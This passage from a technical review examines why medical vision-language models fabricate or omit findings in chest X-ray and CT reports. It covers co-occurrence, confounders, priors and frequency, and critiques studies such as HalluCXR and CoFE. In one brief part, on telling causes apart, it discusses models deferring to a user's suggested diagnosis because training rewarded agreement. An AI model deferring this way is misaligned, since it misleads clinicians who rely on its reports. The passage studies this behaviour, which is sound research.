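where S(a) is the set of descriptions that mention a, and the bars count the descriptions in a set. They added up this value over all pairs of an invented object and another object in the caption. Captions with hallucinations had higher scores than captions without them. However, the formula as printed sums only over invented objects, so a caption without any scores zero automatically. Unless the researchers scored the clean captions in some other way, the comparison says little about co-occurrence.

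Zhou and colleagues also give a simple mathematical model of the carry-over. The first object gets a score, f₁, from its own evidence. The second object's score is f₁ + f₂, where f₂ comes from its own evidence, and the model mentions the object if this sum is above zero. If f₁ is 3 and f₂ is −2, the model mentions the second object even though the evidence is against it. They prove that training with fewer joint appearances lowers the error on the second object. The proof assumes that f₁ carries over, so it explains how the carry-over would cause errors but doesn't show that real models work this way.

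Invented objects also tend to appear later in captions than real ones. *IKOD* (2025) compared eight models and found a gap of 4.8 to 21.8 percentage points in how far into the caption the objects appeared. The models' attention to the image was also slightly lower where invented objects appeared. This is consistent with snowballing, but a model may simply mention the obvious objects first and the doubtful ones last.

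*Reducing Object Hallucination in LVLMs via Emphasizing Image-negative Tokens* (2026) reports that most invented objects were named by words that barely depended on the image, and attributes these errors mainly to the language side of the model. But most real objects were named by such words too, so this finding doesn't show where the errors came from.

In *DRRG*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid the problem by changing the order in which a model writes a radiology report. Their model starts with a fully masked report of 100 tokens and fills it in over 72 steps. At each step it predicts all the missing tokens, keeps those it is most confident about and masks the rest again. A sentence near the start can therefore depend on one near the end. The system scored well on MIMIC-CXR, with an F1 of 0.549 for disease labels.

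The method only partly removes the risk of snowballing, because later steps don't change a token the model has kept, so a confident early error still influences everything that follows. The researchers also gave the model the clinical history and added a component that predicts 14 findings from the image, so the score doesn't isolate the effect of the writing order. A more direct test would change only the opening sentence for the same X-ray, from "there is a pneumothorax" to "there is no pneumothorax", and measure how much the probability of "effusion" changes.

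### Confounders and the adjustment formula

Several research groups describe these errors in terms of causal inference. A confounder is a common cause of two things, which makes them vary together even if neither affects the other. Kumar and colleagues describe a confounder Z that affects both the image X and the report R. Recent chest surgery is a possible example. It can cause a pneumothorax that shows on the X-ray, and a radiologist who reads about the surgery in the patient's history may be more likely to report an effusion.

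The usual way to remove the confounder's influence is the adjustment formula:

P(R | do(X = x)) = Σ_z P(R | X = x, Z = z) P(Z = z)

The expression do(X = x) means that we set the image to x ourselves, instead of selecting the patients who happen to have that image. An ordinary model learns something different:

P(R | X = x) = Σ_z P(R | X = x, Z = z) P(Z = z | X = x)

The two formulas differ only in how they weight the values of Z. The first uses how common each value is among all patients, and the second uses how common it is among patients with this image.

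Suppose x is an X-ray with a visible pneumothorax and a lower chest too blurred to judge. Radiologists report an effusion on such images for 60% of patients who have had surgery and 15% of those who haven't. Only 10% of all patients have had surgery, but 70% of those with such an image have. An ordinary model learns a 46.5% probability that an effusion is reported (0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 15%). The adjusted probability is 19.5% (0.1 × 60% + 0.9 × 15%).

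If the clinic has the same mix of patients as the training data, 46.5% is a better forecast than 19.5% of what a radiologist would report for a patient. Adjustment estimates how much the image contributes apart from its link with surgery. This matters when a developer wants each statement to depend on the image, or when the link with surgery may not hold at another hospital.

To use the formula, researchers have to know Z for every training case, and Z has to include all the important common causes. Public X-ray datasets record only some of the relevant history. Researchers also need examples of each kind of image at every value of Z. If every patient with a certain image has had surgery, the data can't show what radiologists would write about such an image if the patient hadn't had surgery. Z must not be a consequence of the image, because adjusting for one removes part of the effect being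 measured. The confounder has to be whatever makes the findings occur together, such as an injury, an operation or an illness. Co-occurrence can't serve as Z because it is a pattern across patients and has no value for any one patient.

*Cross-Modal Causal Intervention for Medical Report Generation* (2023) uses an alternative called front-door adjustment, which doesn't require the confounder to be known. It relies on a mediator M, an intermediate step through which the image affects the report:

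P(R | do(X = x)) = Σ_m P(M = m | X = x) Σ_x′ P(R | M = m, X = x′) P(X = x′)

This works only if the whole effect of the image passes through M and the confounder doesn't affect M directly. In the paper, the mediators are visual and linguistic features that the network learns. The method doesn't require measuring the confounder, but it assumes that these features meet both conditions, which is hard to check.

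### Masking findings and shuffling sentences

Counterfactual augmentation adds altered cases to the training data to weaken the link between findings that often occur together. Song and colleagues developed one method for each of the two routes.

The first method, for shared image features, uses an image network that divides the X-ray into 49 positions. For each disease, the researchers note which positions matter most to the network's classification. They then pick a disease at random, blank out the features at its positions and delete the sentence that describes it. If that sentence also mentions other diseases, they blank out the features for those as well. The second method, called Cube, addresses the words already written by shuffling the sentences of the training reports. (Kumar and colleagues describe Cube as leaving out certain disease mentions, but the original method changes only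 the order.)

Neither method separates two diseases that share a sentence. For "no pleural effusion or pneumothorax", masking removes both diseases and shuffling moves them together, so one of the most familiar pairs in radiology reports stays intact. Masking could also do some harm, because the positions for two diseases can overlap. Blanking out one disease may hide part of the evidence for another whose sentence is still in the report, and training would then reward the model for writing that sentence without that evidence.

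The researchers applied both methods to five report generators that they had already trained on MIMIC-CXR. The table gives the F1 for disease labels.

| Model | Original | Masking | Shuffling | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Show-Tell | 0.235 | 0.244 | 0.256 | 0.252 |
| Top-Down | 0.209 | 0.224 | 0.225 | 0.244 |
| Transformer | 0.294 | 0.316 | 0.301 | 0.320 |
| R2Gen | 0.366 | 0.370 | 0.385 | 0.392 |
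| R2GenCMN | 0.347 | 0.367 | 0.354 | 0.371 |

Every model improved, with gains of about 0.02 to 0.03 from using both methods. Altering more of the training data did not always help, since masking worked best when applied to 25% of the cases. Shuffling more reports kept raising the F1 but lowered the word overlap with the radiologists' reports, as expected if the model had stopped copying the reports' usual order.

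The researchers also tested a model on IU X-Ray, a smaller dataset from another source, without training it further. F1 rose from 0.519 to 0.542, so the benefit was not limited to the hospital that supplied the training data. However, training on the altered cases added ten passes, which may account for some of the improvement if the original models did not get the same.

These F1 scores also combine errors of every kind, so they don't show how often a model reported a nonexistent effusion in a patient who had only a pneumothorax, which is the error the methods were designed to prevent. *SHOVIR* (Ruffini, Salmé and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark aimed more directly at visual shortcuts in report generation.

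### Exchanging patches between patients

Li, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Learning with Counterfactual Explanations for Radiology Report Generation*, alter the image itself. Their method, CoFE, works as follows:

1. For each training X-ray, it searches a bank of 1,380 cases for the one with the most similar report but a different diagnosis.
2. It replaces one small patch of the first image with the patch at the same position in the second, trying the positions in turn.
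3. After each replacement, a classifier predicts the diagnosis. The search stops when the prediction changes.

The resulting image I′ is a counterfactual version of the original image I. A contrastive loss then trains the encoder to match the original report T more closely to I than to I′:

L = − log [exp(s(I, T)/τ) / (exp(s(I, T)/τ) + exp(s(I′, T)/τ))]

Here, s measures similarity, and τ is a temperature that controls how sharply the loss separates the two images. The loss is low when I is much more similar to the report than I′ is. Because the two images differ in only one patch, the encoder has to use that patch to distinguish them.

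On MIMIC-CXR, adding this loss raised F1 from 0.366 to 0.405. Precision rose from 0.463 to 0.489 and recall from 0.355 to 0.370, so the model fabricated and omitted fewer findings, at least according to the automatic labels. Choosing a similar second case also helped. On IU X-Ray, the full method scored 0.731 on CIDEr, a measure of text similarity, compared with 0.706 when the second case was random and 0.698 without the counterfactual loss.

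There are two reasons to doubt that CoFE works by separating diseases that occur together. First, when a patient had several diseases, the researchers kept one label at random, so the method never deliberately isolates one member of a pair. Second, CoFE uses the classifier's predictions to identify which patch matters. If the classifier has learned to recognise pneumothorax by the chest drain, swapping a patch of the drain could change its prediction, and CoFE would then train the encoder to rely more on the drain. The most frequently replaced patches were in a plausible area, around the heart and lungs, but that doesn't rule out this problem.

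Li and colleagues argue that exchanging patches doesn't disrupt the anatomy, because chest X-rays look alike and the patches come from the same position. They don't report having radiologists check this. Two patients' ribs and heart borders rarely line up exactly, so a pasted patch could leave visible edges or a broken rib line. The encoder could then lower its loss by detecting the edges instead of the disease. Unrealistic images matter less in training if accuracy on real X-rays improves, as it did here. They are a more serious problem in tests for shortcuts, because artifacts from the edit might be what changes the model's answer.

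### Photographs described alongside a chest X-ray

Current leading models also report findings that fit the rest of the case better than they fit the image. *Trick-or-Treat* (Banerjee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) paired each of 40 real chest X-rays with two synthetic photographs of the same imaginary patient. The matched photograph showed a visible sign of the same disease as the X-ray, such as the crusted blisters of chickenpox when the X-ray showed signs of a lung infection. The mismatched photograph showed something similar but unrelated, such as ordinary acne. Physicians checked the images.

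The researchers asked three models to describe each photograph, first alone and then together with the X-ray. Another model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, judged whether the description of the photograph included a significant abnormality that wasn't in the photograph or missed one that was. The table shows the error rates for the photograph alone and with the X-ray.

| Model | Fabrications, matched | Omissions, matched | Fabrications, mismatched |
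|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 25% → 17.5% | 27.5% → 12.5% | 25% → 45% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 12.5% → 2.5% | 10% → 2.5% | 37.5% → 57.5% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 10% → 7.5% | 7.5% → 2.5% | 35% → 45% |

With a mismatched photograph, adding the X-ray increased fabrications in all three models. The increase was significant for the three combined (p < 0.001) and for Claude and GPT-6 Astra individually, but not for Gemini (p = 0.22). In one case, GPT-6 Astra correctly noted from the photograph alone that a person's fingernails were covered in yellow polish. When it also had an X-ray showing fluid around both lungs, it described the nails as discoloured, thickened and excessively curved. These are signs of yellow nail syndrome, a rare disease that can also cause fluid around the lungs.

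The associations in this test are medically real, and they helped when the photograph matched the X-ray, with omissions falling significantly across the three models (p = 0.003). Whether the X-ray reduces errors overall therefore depends on how often the two images match. For GPT-6 Astra, the share of photographs with any error fell by 12.5 percentage points in matched pairs and rose by 17.5 points in mismatched ones, so the X-ray would reduce its errors overall only if more than about 58% of the pairs were matched. For Gemini, the same calculation gives 80%. These thresholds are rough because the test had only 40 photographs of each type.

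Better average accuracy wouldn't make the nail description acceptable, though, because the prompt was to describe only what was visible in the photograph. A doctor who suspects yellow nail syndrome can say so without claiming to see thickened nails. A reader who trusts the description would count the X-ray's evidence twice, once from the X-ray itself and again from the nail finding inferred from it.

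The photographs were synthetic and deliberately deceptive, so the error rates don't measure how often models make such mistakes in a clinic. An AI judge may also have misjudged some of the descriptions. Both limitations apply with and without the X-ray, so they are less likely to explain the difference between those conditions. The comparison did not include a normal X-ray, which would have shown whether adding any second image increases fabrications.

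The prompt also required the models to describe the X-ray before the photograph. A model could therefore have taken the suspected disease from the X-ray itself or from its own description of it. Asking for the photograph's description first would help distinguish these two possibilities.

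## How the frequency of a finding shapes errors

The presence of one finding can raise the probability a model gives to another, and so can the other finding's frequency in the training data. This frequency sets the model's starting probability for the finding, which can determine what the model writes when the image is hard to read.

### The same evidence at different frequencies

In odds form, Bayes' rule is

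odds after the image = odds before the image × [P(evidence | finding) / P(evidence | no finding)]

Suppose an X-ray shows a hazy area that is three times as likely in patients with a certain finding as in patients without it. If 28% of patients have the finding, the haziness raises the odds from 0.39 to 1.17, a probability of 54%. If only 5% have it, the same haziness raises the probability to 14%. A model that writes whichever statement is more likely will report the finding in the first case and deny it in the second. For a rare finding, even much stronger evidence may not be enough for the model to report it. If 2% of patients have the finding, evidence twenty times as likely with it as without it raises the probability to only 29%.

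If a finding has prevalence π, the probability that it is present, given the evidence, exceeds 50% only when that evidence is more than (1 − π)/π times as likely with the finding as without it. This threshold is about 2.6 at a prevalence of 28%, 19 at 5% and 49 at 2%.

A model can have very different error rates for two findings even if it distinguishes presence from absence equally well for both. Suppose it has an AUC of 0.92 for each, one finding has a prevalence of 28% and the other 2%, and the model always reports a finding as present or absent, whichever is more likely. If the scores of patients with and without each finding follow normal distributions of equal width, the model misses 30% of the common finding's cases and 83% of the rare one's. It fabricates the common finding in 7% of the patients who don't have it, and the rare one in 0.2%.

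But even the common finding appears in only about 25% of this model's reports, although 28% of patients have it. Bayes' rule explains why models fabricate common findings more often than rare ones, but if a model reports a finding more often than it occurs, there must be some other cause, such as a prior based on different patients or a general tendency to answer "yes".

Rare findings also give a model fewer examples to learn from, so the encoder may never learn to recognize their signs properly. This problem is separate from a low prior, which makes the model less likely to report a finding even when the encoder has detected it.

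### When a base rate leads to errors

If the training data match the patients, a model that follows these probabilities makes fewer errors in total than one that ignores them. When it reports a finding that has a 54% probability, it will still be wrong 46% of the time. "Possible effusion" would be more accurate than "There is an effusion", which omits that uncertainty.

The prior causes avoidable errors when the patient population changes. A model that learned a prevalence of 28% and then works in a clinic where it is 5% will assign the finding a probability of 54% based on the hazy area, when the correct figure is 14%. About six in seven of the findings it reports on such evidence will be fabricated. A model moved from a clinic where a disease is rare to a ward where it is common will instead omit cases that it should have reported on the same evidence.

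The prevalence a model learns also depends on who labelled the data. *Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning* (2026) compares labels for about 650 X-rays. One person reading the images marked an enlarged heart in 23.5% of them and a second marked it in 3.2%, while two people labelling the reports found it in 2.9% and 2.6%. For pneumothorax, the rates from all the sources were between 0.6% and 1.2%. A model trained on the first image reader's labels would start with a prior for an enlarged heart about seven times as high as a model trained on the second's.

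Another reason to depart from the likelier statement is that some errors do more harm than others. The *CARE-X* (2026) evaluation includes 1,047 chest X-rays from a cardiac intensive care unit in India, and three findings that can be dangerous to miss were uncommon among them. Pneumoperitoneum, or free air in the abdomen, which can come from a perforated bowel, appeared in only 2.6%. Mediastinal shift, in which the heart and the structures around it move to one side, appeared in 2.9%, and fractures appeared in 3.5%.

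If an omission does ten times as much harm as a fabrication, the expected harm is lowest when the model reports every finding with a probability above 1/11, or about 9%. For pneumoperitoneum, the evidence then has to be about 4 times as likely with the finding as without it, instead of 37 times. The model would fabricate the finding more often, which is acceptable only if someone checks the result before acting on it. These harms are not part of the next-token training loss, which depends only on the probability of each word.

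### The HalluCXR benchmark

Wang and Li (2026), in *HalluCXR*, looked for this pattern in six models. They gave each model 856 frontal X-rays from MIMIC-CXR, with three prompts per image, producing 15,408 outputs. One prompt asked for a description of all findings, one asked whether a particular finding was present, and one asked for a differential diagnosis, a list of diseases that could explain the image. Five of the models generate text, while the sixth, BiomedCLIP, only selects labels that match the image.

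A program searched each output for 12 findings, allowed for negation, and compared the results with labels taken from the radiologists' reports. It found at least one error in 61.9% of BiomedCLIP's outputs and 82.3% of Qwen2-VL's, and the other models fell in between. These rates count omissions as well as fabrications.

| Most often fabricated | Rate | Most often omitted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
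| Lung opacity | 29.6% | Enlarged cardiomediastinum | 79.8% |
| Pleural effusion | 28.2% | Fracture | 75.0% |
| Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | 24.1% | Pneumothorax | 71.2% |

(The cardiomediastinum is the heart together with the structures around it in the middle of the chest.)

The three findings that the models fabricated most often were also the three most common in the test set, each present in 27% to 32% of the images. The three they omitted most often were each present in fewer than 4%. Wang and Li consider this consistent with a frequency bias that the models learned from their training data.

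### Testing the frequency explanation

The benchmark measures how common each finding is in the test images, not in the models' training data. OpenAI and Google don't disclose the training data of GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash, so outsiders can't check how often fractures appear in it. The comparison assumes that findings common in one Boston hospital were also common in the training data of six models, which is plausible for effusions but unverified.

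The estimates for the rare findings also come from very few images, 21 with a pneumothorax and 18 with a fracture. If we treat the 18 as independent, the 95% interval for the fracture omission rate runs from roughly 52% to 89%. Running six models with three prompts produces more outputs but doesn't add fracture cases. The images aren't fully independent either, since all 856 came from 220 patients.

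The effect of frequency is also hard to separate from that of difficulty. A pneumothorax or a broken rib can be subtle, whereas "lung opacity" covers almost any unusual white area in the lung. The models might have missed fractures at a similar rate even if fractures had been common in their training data. A model that describes "an enlarged heart" when the label is "enlarged cardiomediastinum" may be scored as making both a fabrication and an omission, though its answer is nearly right.

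The reference labels make the problem worse because they miss findings that the reports omit. For *Positive-Unlabeled Preference Optimization For Chest X-ray Report Generation* (2026), two radiologists reread images from CheXpert. In 43.8% of the cases where at least one of them saw a definite or probable enlarged heart, the original report didn't mention it. The 24.1% fabrication rate for cardiomegaly may therefore include correct findings that the reports left out, although it is unknown how many there are in MIMIC-CXR.

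The balance of errors doesn't fit a well-matched prior either. Omissions outnumber fabrications for both findings in the equal-skill example above, but in HalluCXR there were 22,560 fabrications and 13,542 omissions. The prompts explain part of this. One asked for a differential diagnosis, which encourages a model to name diseases that may be absent, and it led to 8,375 of the fabrications.

A model's default answer also seems to affect its errors. On the yes/no questions, LLaVA-NeXT had a balanced accuracy of 50.0% and Gemini 3 Flash 52.7%, because both defaulted to "yes". Qwen2-VL defaulted to "no" and recognised only 20.8% of the findings that were present. All three models answered the same questions about the same images, so the frequency of findings in the test set can't explain why their defaults differed.

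HalluCXR provides reasonable evidence that these models fabricate common findings and omit rare ones, but much weaker evidence that training frequency is the reason.

### Errors on normal images

Normal X-rays test fabrication separately from omission, because they contain no findings for a model to omit. HalluCXR includes 153 images whose reports gave no positive finding. The table shows the share of outputs in which the program detected an error.

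| Model | Normal images | All images |
|---|---|---|
| BiomedCLIP | 7.6% | 61.9% |
| Qwen2-VL | 43.4% | 82.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 54.0% | 71.1% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 69.3% | 67.1% |
| InternVL2 | 70.8% | 76.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89.1% | 71.2% |

All five text-generating models fabricated findings in a large share of these outputs, partly because of the yes/no prompt. A normal image has no positive finding to ask about, so the right answer is always "no", and a model that always answers "yes" gets every question wrong.

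Wang and Li claim that hallucinations are most severe for normal images. They had another model rate the severity of each error, and 51.9% of the ratings for normal images were in the most dangerous category, against 27.4% to 43.8% for abnormal ones. These percentages appear to be shares of hallucinations, not of outputs. Averaged over the six models, about 58% of the outputs for normal images contained a severe error, compared with 65% for images with a single finding. Several milder errors, such as placing a real effusion on the wrong side, can't occur when the image is normal, so the remaining errors will look more serious on average.

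The judge is also prone to false positives. In a validation sample, it flagged 34 of the 38 outputs that human annotators marked as free of hallucinations. On normal images, it reported severe errors in 32.8% of BiomedCLIP's outputs, more than four times the share in which the program found any error. The program's rates are therefore safer to use for normal images.

Wang and Li's explanation is that training collections contain too many abnormal reports. A different experiment shows that abnormal text can cause fabrications when a model receives it along with the image. *When Retrieval Hurts* (2026) examines report generators that look up a similar earlier case and use its report as a guide. From a pool of 400 studies, the system matched 24 of 28 normal X-rays with an abnormal case. Across all the studies tested, 76% of the generated reports gained an unsupported finding that the researchers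 could trace to the retrieved text, while the omission rate fell only from 0.80 to 0.74. The sample of normal images is small, and because the abnormal text entered through the prompt, the experiment doesn't measure how abnormal reports affect a model during training.

### Precision, prevalence and random reports

Precision is the share of reported findings that are actually present. Quigley and colleagues found a correlation of 0.89 between RadTex's precision for each finding and how often that finding occurred in the training reports. The correlations for two other report generators were 0.78 and 0.62. Quigley and colleagues suggest that a better balance of findings in the training data could reduce hallucinations.

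But precision rises with prevalence even if a model treats every finding alike. With a sensitivity s (the share of cases it detects) and a specificity c (the share of patients without the finding whom it correctly clears),

precision = sπ / [sπ + (1 − c)(1 − π)]

A model's precision falls as a finding becomes rarer, even if its sensitivity and specificity stay the same. For example, a model with 60% sensitivity and 95% specificity for every finding would report 180 real cases and 35 false ones in 1,000 patients if the prevalence were 30%, a precision of 84%. At a prevalence of 2%, it would report 12 real cases and 49 false ones, a precision of 20%.

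Quigley and colleagues used random training reports as a baseline. A random report that mentions an effusion is correct only if the patient happens to have one, so its precision equals the prevalence of effusion. The researchers note that the upward trend appears for these reports too. The correlation calculated from their results for each finding is 0.83, nearly as high as RadTex's 0.89. RadTex's correlation is therefore almost no evidence that training frequency affected what the model learned.

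The random reports still provide a rough estimate of each finding's prevalence in the test set, which we can use to calculate how often RadTex reported a finding in images that lacked it. The table uses the version of RadTex that writes without prompts.

| Finding | Prevalence | False among reported cases | Reported when absent | Missed when present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pleural effusion | 35% | 46% | 26% | 42% |
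| Oedema | 27% | 53% | 17% | 58% |
| Consolidation | 9% | 85% | 8% | 85% |
| Fracture | 2% | 92% | 1–2% | 93% |

RadTex was much more likely to report an effusion in a patient without an effusion than a fracture in a patient without a fracture. Yet when it did report a fracture, it was nearly always wrong. Whether fabrication looks worse for common or rare findings therefore depends on whether it is measured out of all patients without the finding or out of all the times the model reports it. HalluCXR's high fabrication rates for common findings are compatible with RadTex's high precision for common findings, and a claim that a model "hallucinates rare findings more" is unclear without a denominator.

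RadTex reported consolidation in about 9% of the images, which matches the prevalence of consolidation, but mostly in the wrong patients. The model draws each word at random from the likely candidates, so it can reproduce the frequency of a finding without recognising it.

Raw counts of errors are even harder to interpret. *CogRad* (Khan, Maqsood and colleagues, 2026) tested a report generator on CheXpert Plus. Of the findings and devices the generator mentioned, 44.1% were missing from the radiologist's report, and it omitted 40.9% of the findings and devices in the radiologist's report. Pneumothorax, effusion, lung opacity and consolidation were among both the five most frequent fabrications and the five most frequent omissions. They may appear in both lists simply because a finding that comes up often gives a model more chances to make both kinds of error. The overlap doesn't look like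 the result of a model over-reporting common findings and missing rare ones.

Khan and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate the effect of the case mix from a weakness in the model. They think some of the errors occur because CheXpert Plus has many inpatients with acute disease. The fabrication rate was almost the same, at 43.7%, on IU X-Ray, which consists of outpatients, but that test used a separately trained version of the model.

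### Rare findings in CT reports

The clearest evidence of omissions comes from CT. In *Generating Reports or Repeating Templates?*, Maye-Lasserre, Li and colleagues (2026) tested report generators on CT-RATE, a collection of 25,678 chest CT studies. They ranked 18 findings by prevalence and compared recall (the share of real cases that the reports mention) between the rarest quarter and the most common quarter.

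| Model | Recall, rarest findings | Recall, commonest findings |
|---|---|---|
| CT-CHAT | 3.5% | 20.7% |
| HULU-Med | 5.8% | 30.0% |
| Reg2RG | 8.8% | 19.5% |
| SAMF | 0.0% | 18.7% |
| CLarGen | 62.8% | 62.2% |

The first four models missed at least 70% of even the common findings, and SAMF missed every case of the rare ones. The researchers call this template collapse, because the models kept producing a few generic reports, often describing a normal scan. The reports still scored well on word overlap. HalluCXR's models mostly made the opposite error, reporting disease in normal images, so medical multimodal models do not all err in the same direction. A model trained heavily on routine reports may learn to describe most scans as normal, while a general-purpose model asked for a diagnosis may tend to report disease.

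In CLarGen, the researchers' own system, a separate classifier trained to give rare findings extra weight first decides which findings are present. A language model then writes the report from that list and from similar earlier reports. CLarGen's recall was the same for rare and common findings. The scans evidently contained usable signs of the rare findings, so the other models' omissions weren't inevitable.

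The comparison can't show whether those models failed to detect the signs or detected them and left them out. CLarGen differs in its image encoder, classifier and way of writing reports, and any of these could have helped. It had higher recall but also produced more false findings than the most conservative baseline, CT-CHAT, with an average precision of 40.5% against 49.3%.

### Medical codes and facts seen once

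A text-only study, *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (Born, Kambhatla and colleagues, 2026), found almost no effect of frequency. It had Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 assign codes from SNOMED CT, a standard catalogue of medical concepts, to phrases in hospital discharge summaries. A code counted as hallucinated if it didn't exist in the current US edition. Without a lookup tool, the models hallucinated between 10.9% and 19.3% of the codes, depending on the model and the set-up.

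The correlation between a concept's frequency and its hallucination rate was statistically significant but tiny (−0.039). The frequency of the phrase itself had no significant correlation with hallucination rate. Many of the phrases with the most invented codes were abbreviations for routine blood tests, such as MCV and RDW, which are common in hospital notes.

This result weakens any general rule that rare things cause hallucinations, but it provides little evidence about images. Born and colleagues estimated frequencies from 100,000 discharge summaries, not from the models' training data. A discharge summary typically contains the name of a blood test but not its SNOMED code, so "MCV" could appear many times in the training data and its code only rarely. The researchers also work for a company that sells a competing coding system, although the correlation doesn't obviously serve the company's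 interests.

Recalling a code is close to the problem in a well-known theory of hallucination, presented in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), by Kalai and Vempala. The theory covers arbitrary facts, such as a person's birthday, that nobody could work out from the rest of the training data. A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often its statements are true. Under certain assumptions, a calibrated model must hallucinate such facts at a rate close to the share of them that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of the birthdays appear only once, the model should get roughly 20% wrong, even if every birthday in the data is correct.

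The number of facts that appear only once in a collection helps estimate how many are missing from it. If many birthdays appear only once, the collection has probably missed many others. A calibrated model assigns some probability to possible dates for those missing birthdays, even though the collection doesn't contain the correct ones.

A model doesn't have to fabricate findings that appear only once among its training images. Whether a rib is broken isn't an arbitrary fact, because the image contains evidence about it, and a model can learn what fractures look like from other patients. Kalai and Vempala say that their argument gives no statistical reason for hallucinations on systematic facts such as arithmetic. Recognising a fracture is less exact than arithmetic, but it also depends on a rule that applies to new cases.

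*Innovation* (2026), a follow-up to the theory, points out that the guarantee is uninformative when the training corpus is too large relative to the number of statements missing from it. The 14 CheXpert labels allow only a few basic statements, and a large collection of reports will contain each of them many times. The number of labels seen only once therefore gives no useful bound on errors.

The theory applies more directly to details in a report that the model can't get from the image, such as the date of an operation or the size of a nodule on a scan it never received. It may also matter for knowledge about very rare diseases, if the model has to recall an isolated fact from its training text.

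The later *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) argues more broadly that ordinary training objectives lead to errors even when the training data contain none. This is consistent with the hazy X-ray above, where the image leaves the probability at 54% and even a model with perfect data and the right prior has to choose between two statements.

### Changing the frequency and nothing else

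To show that frequency causes errors, an experiment has to change how often something appears in training and keep the rest of the data the same. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) did this with text by varying how often a person's name occurred with one institution compared with another. Each person always appeared in 40 training sentences, and the people and test prompts stayed the same. The experiment tested five levels of exposure for each of nine combinations of model and random seed. In all nine, greater exposure tended to strengthen the model's preference for an institution. The average slope varied about tenfold, from 0.054 for Llama to 0.531 for Ministral. Frequency therefore had a causal effect in each of these models, but the strength of the effect in one would be a poor guide to its strength in another.

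*Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) tested a related intervention, repeating a small part of the training examples. This deliberately made the models miscalibrated but left the share of facts seen once unchanged. Hallucinations fell by up to 40%, and the reduction was significant in six of eight set-ups. The result is consistent with Kalai and Vempala's bound, which covers only calibrated models. It shows that the number of times a model is trained on an example can change its hallucination rate even when the share of facts seen once stays the same.

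Neither experiment used images, which can provide evidence that outweighs a prior. The hospital experiment by Zech and colleagues has a similar design, but it tested whether models used the hospital as a cue and kept the overall frequency of pneumonia fixed.

Artificial images would make a finding's frequency easy to control. In *Rethinking Contrastive Targets in Radiology Language-Image Pretraining*, Gao, Kumar and colleagues (2026) built CLEVR-Radiology, a set of pictures that each contain two cubes, a sphere and a cylinder. The objects stand in for anatomy, and an unusual colour, size or material stands in for a finding. A program writes the matching reports, so every label is correct. The researchers used the set to study failures of contrastive training, but someone could use the same design to train report generators on data in which one finding appears in, say, 1%, 5% or 25% of the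 pictures.

With real X-rays, a researcher could remove or add fracture cases in the same way, replace them with otherwise similar patients, and test every model on one fixed set of images. The researcher would need to measure both omissions and the AUC for fractures. If omissions rose as fractures became rarer but the AUC stayed the same, the model could still detect fractures and had only become less likely to report them. If the AUC fell too, the model had also become worse at recognising fractures, and correcting its prior would not be enough.

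## Separating shortcut errors from other causes

A model that misses a fracture may have learned too low a prior for fractures, or its encoder may be unable to detect them. The cause of any single false statement is equally unclear from the statement alone. If a model writes "There is a small pneumothorax" about a patient who has none, it may have reacted to a chest drain, mistaken a skin fold for the edge of the lung, or agreed with a doctor who had suggested the diagnosis.

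Experts can't reliably tell the cause from the case alone. Lotfinia and colleagues asked two radiologists to name the likely cause of 22 answers, 21 of them errors by Gemma-4-26B or the image-only classifier. The radiologists chose the same category for only seven. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.078, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The sample is small, but the result suggests that to find the cause, researchers need to run an experiment where they change one thing and see whether the false statement goes away.

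### Rival explanations

An encoder may turn X-rays with and without a pneumothorax into nearly the same vectors, in which case the later parts of the model can't tell them apart. Researchers can check this by training a linear probe, a simple classifier, on the model's internal vectors. If the probe separates the two kinds of image but the model's answers don't, the information was there and the model failed to use it. If the probe fails too, the encoder is the more likely cause, although a more complex classifier might still have separated the images.

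A model may also detect the signs but lack the knowledge to interpret them. A researcher can test for this by describing the signs in words and asking for the diagnosis. In a similar test on ProbMed, a benchmark described below, models received image descriptions written by GPT-4o and reasoned step by step. Their performance improved substantially, so they had at least some of the knowledge and lacked the visual information. The descriptions may have given away part of the answer, though.

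Patient context is harder to judge because a history is legitimate evidence. A model that reports pneumonia on a hazy X-ray of a patient with fever and a cough may be reasoning well. It makes a mistake if it misreads the record, such as by taking "no history of heart failure" as a history of heart failure, or if the history outweighs a clear image. The natural test is to change the history while keeping the image and question the same. *MC-CXR* (2026) is a benchmark for disruption by patient context on chest X-rays.

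Researchers need a similar test for deference to the user, asking the same question with opposite suggestions ("I think this is pneumonia", "I think the lungs are clear"). If the model makes the false statement only when the suggestion matches it, the suggestion contributed to the error. If the model makes it with both suggestions, something else must explain the error.

Deference is easy to confuse with the language prior, because a question can itself be a suggestion. "Is there a polyp?" implies that someone suspects one. A model may answer "yes" because such questions usually had that answer in its training data, or because its training rewarded agreement with users. Asking "Is the colon free of polyps?" would help to distinguish the two causes. A model that tends to agree would say "yes", meaning there is no polyp, while a model that has learned to expect polyps whenever a question mentions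 them would say "no".

MedHEval, a benchmark from 2025, sorts medical hallucinations into visual misinterpretation, knowledge deficiency and context misalignment. These categories describe errors rather than their causes, and shortcuts learned from biased data can lead to all three. A model that mistakes a drain for a pneumothorax has misinterpreted the image. One that has learned from its training reports that a pneumothorax always comes with an effusion has incorrect medical knowledge. One that has learned to write "unchanged" without an earlier scan produces a statement that doesn't fit its context. The link to bias is weakest for knowledge deficiency, since most gaps in knowledge probably come from missing examples rather than biased ones.

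These causes also work together. In the earlier example of the clean scan, evidence of 20 to 1 against the finding lowered a prior of 80% to 17%. Suppose the 80% now comes from the wording of the question, and a weaker encoder extracts evidence of only 3 to 1 against the finding from the same image. The odds are then 4 to 3 in favor of the finding, or 57%, and the model fabricates it. Either a better encoder or a prior of 50% would have prevented the error. It is therefore more useful to ask which change would remove the error with the least harm to other answers than whether the prior or the encoder was the real cause.

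### Hiding the finding in SHOVIR

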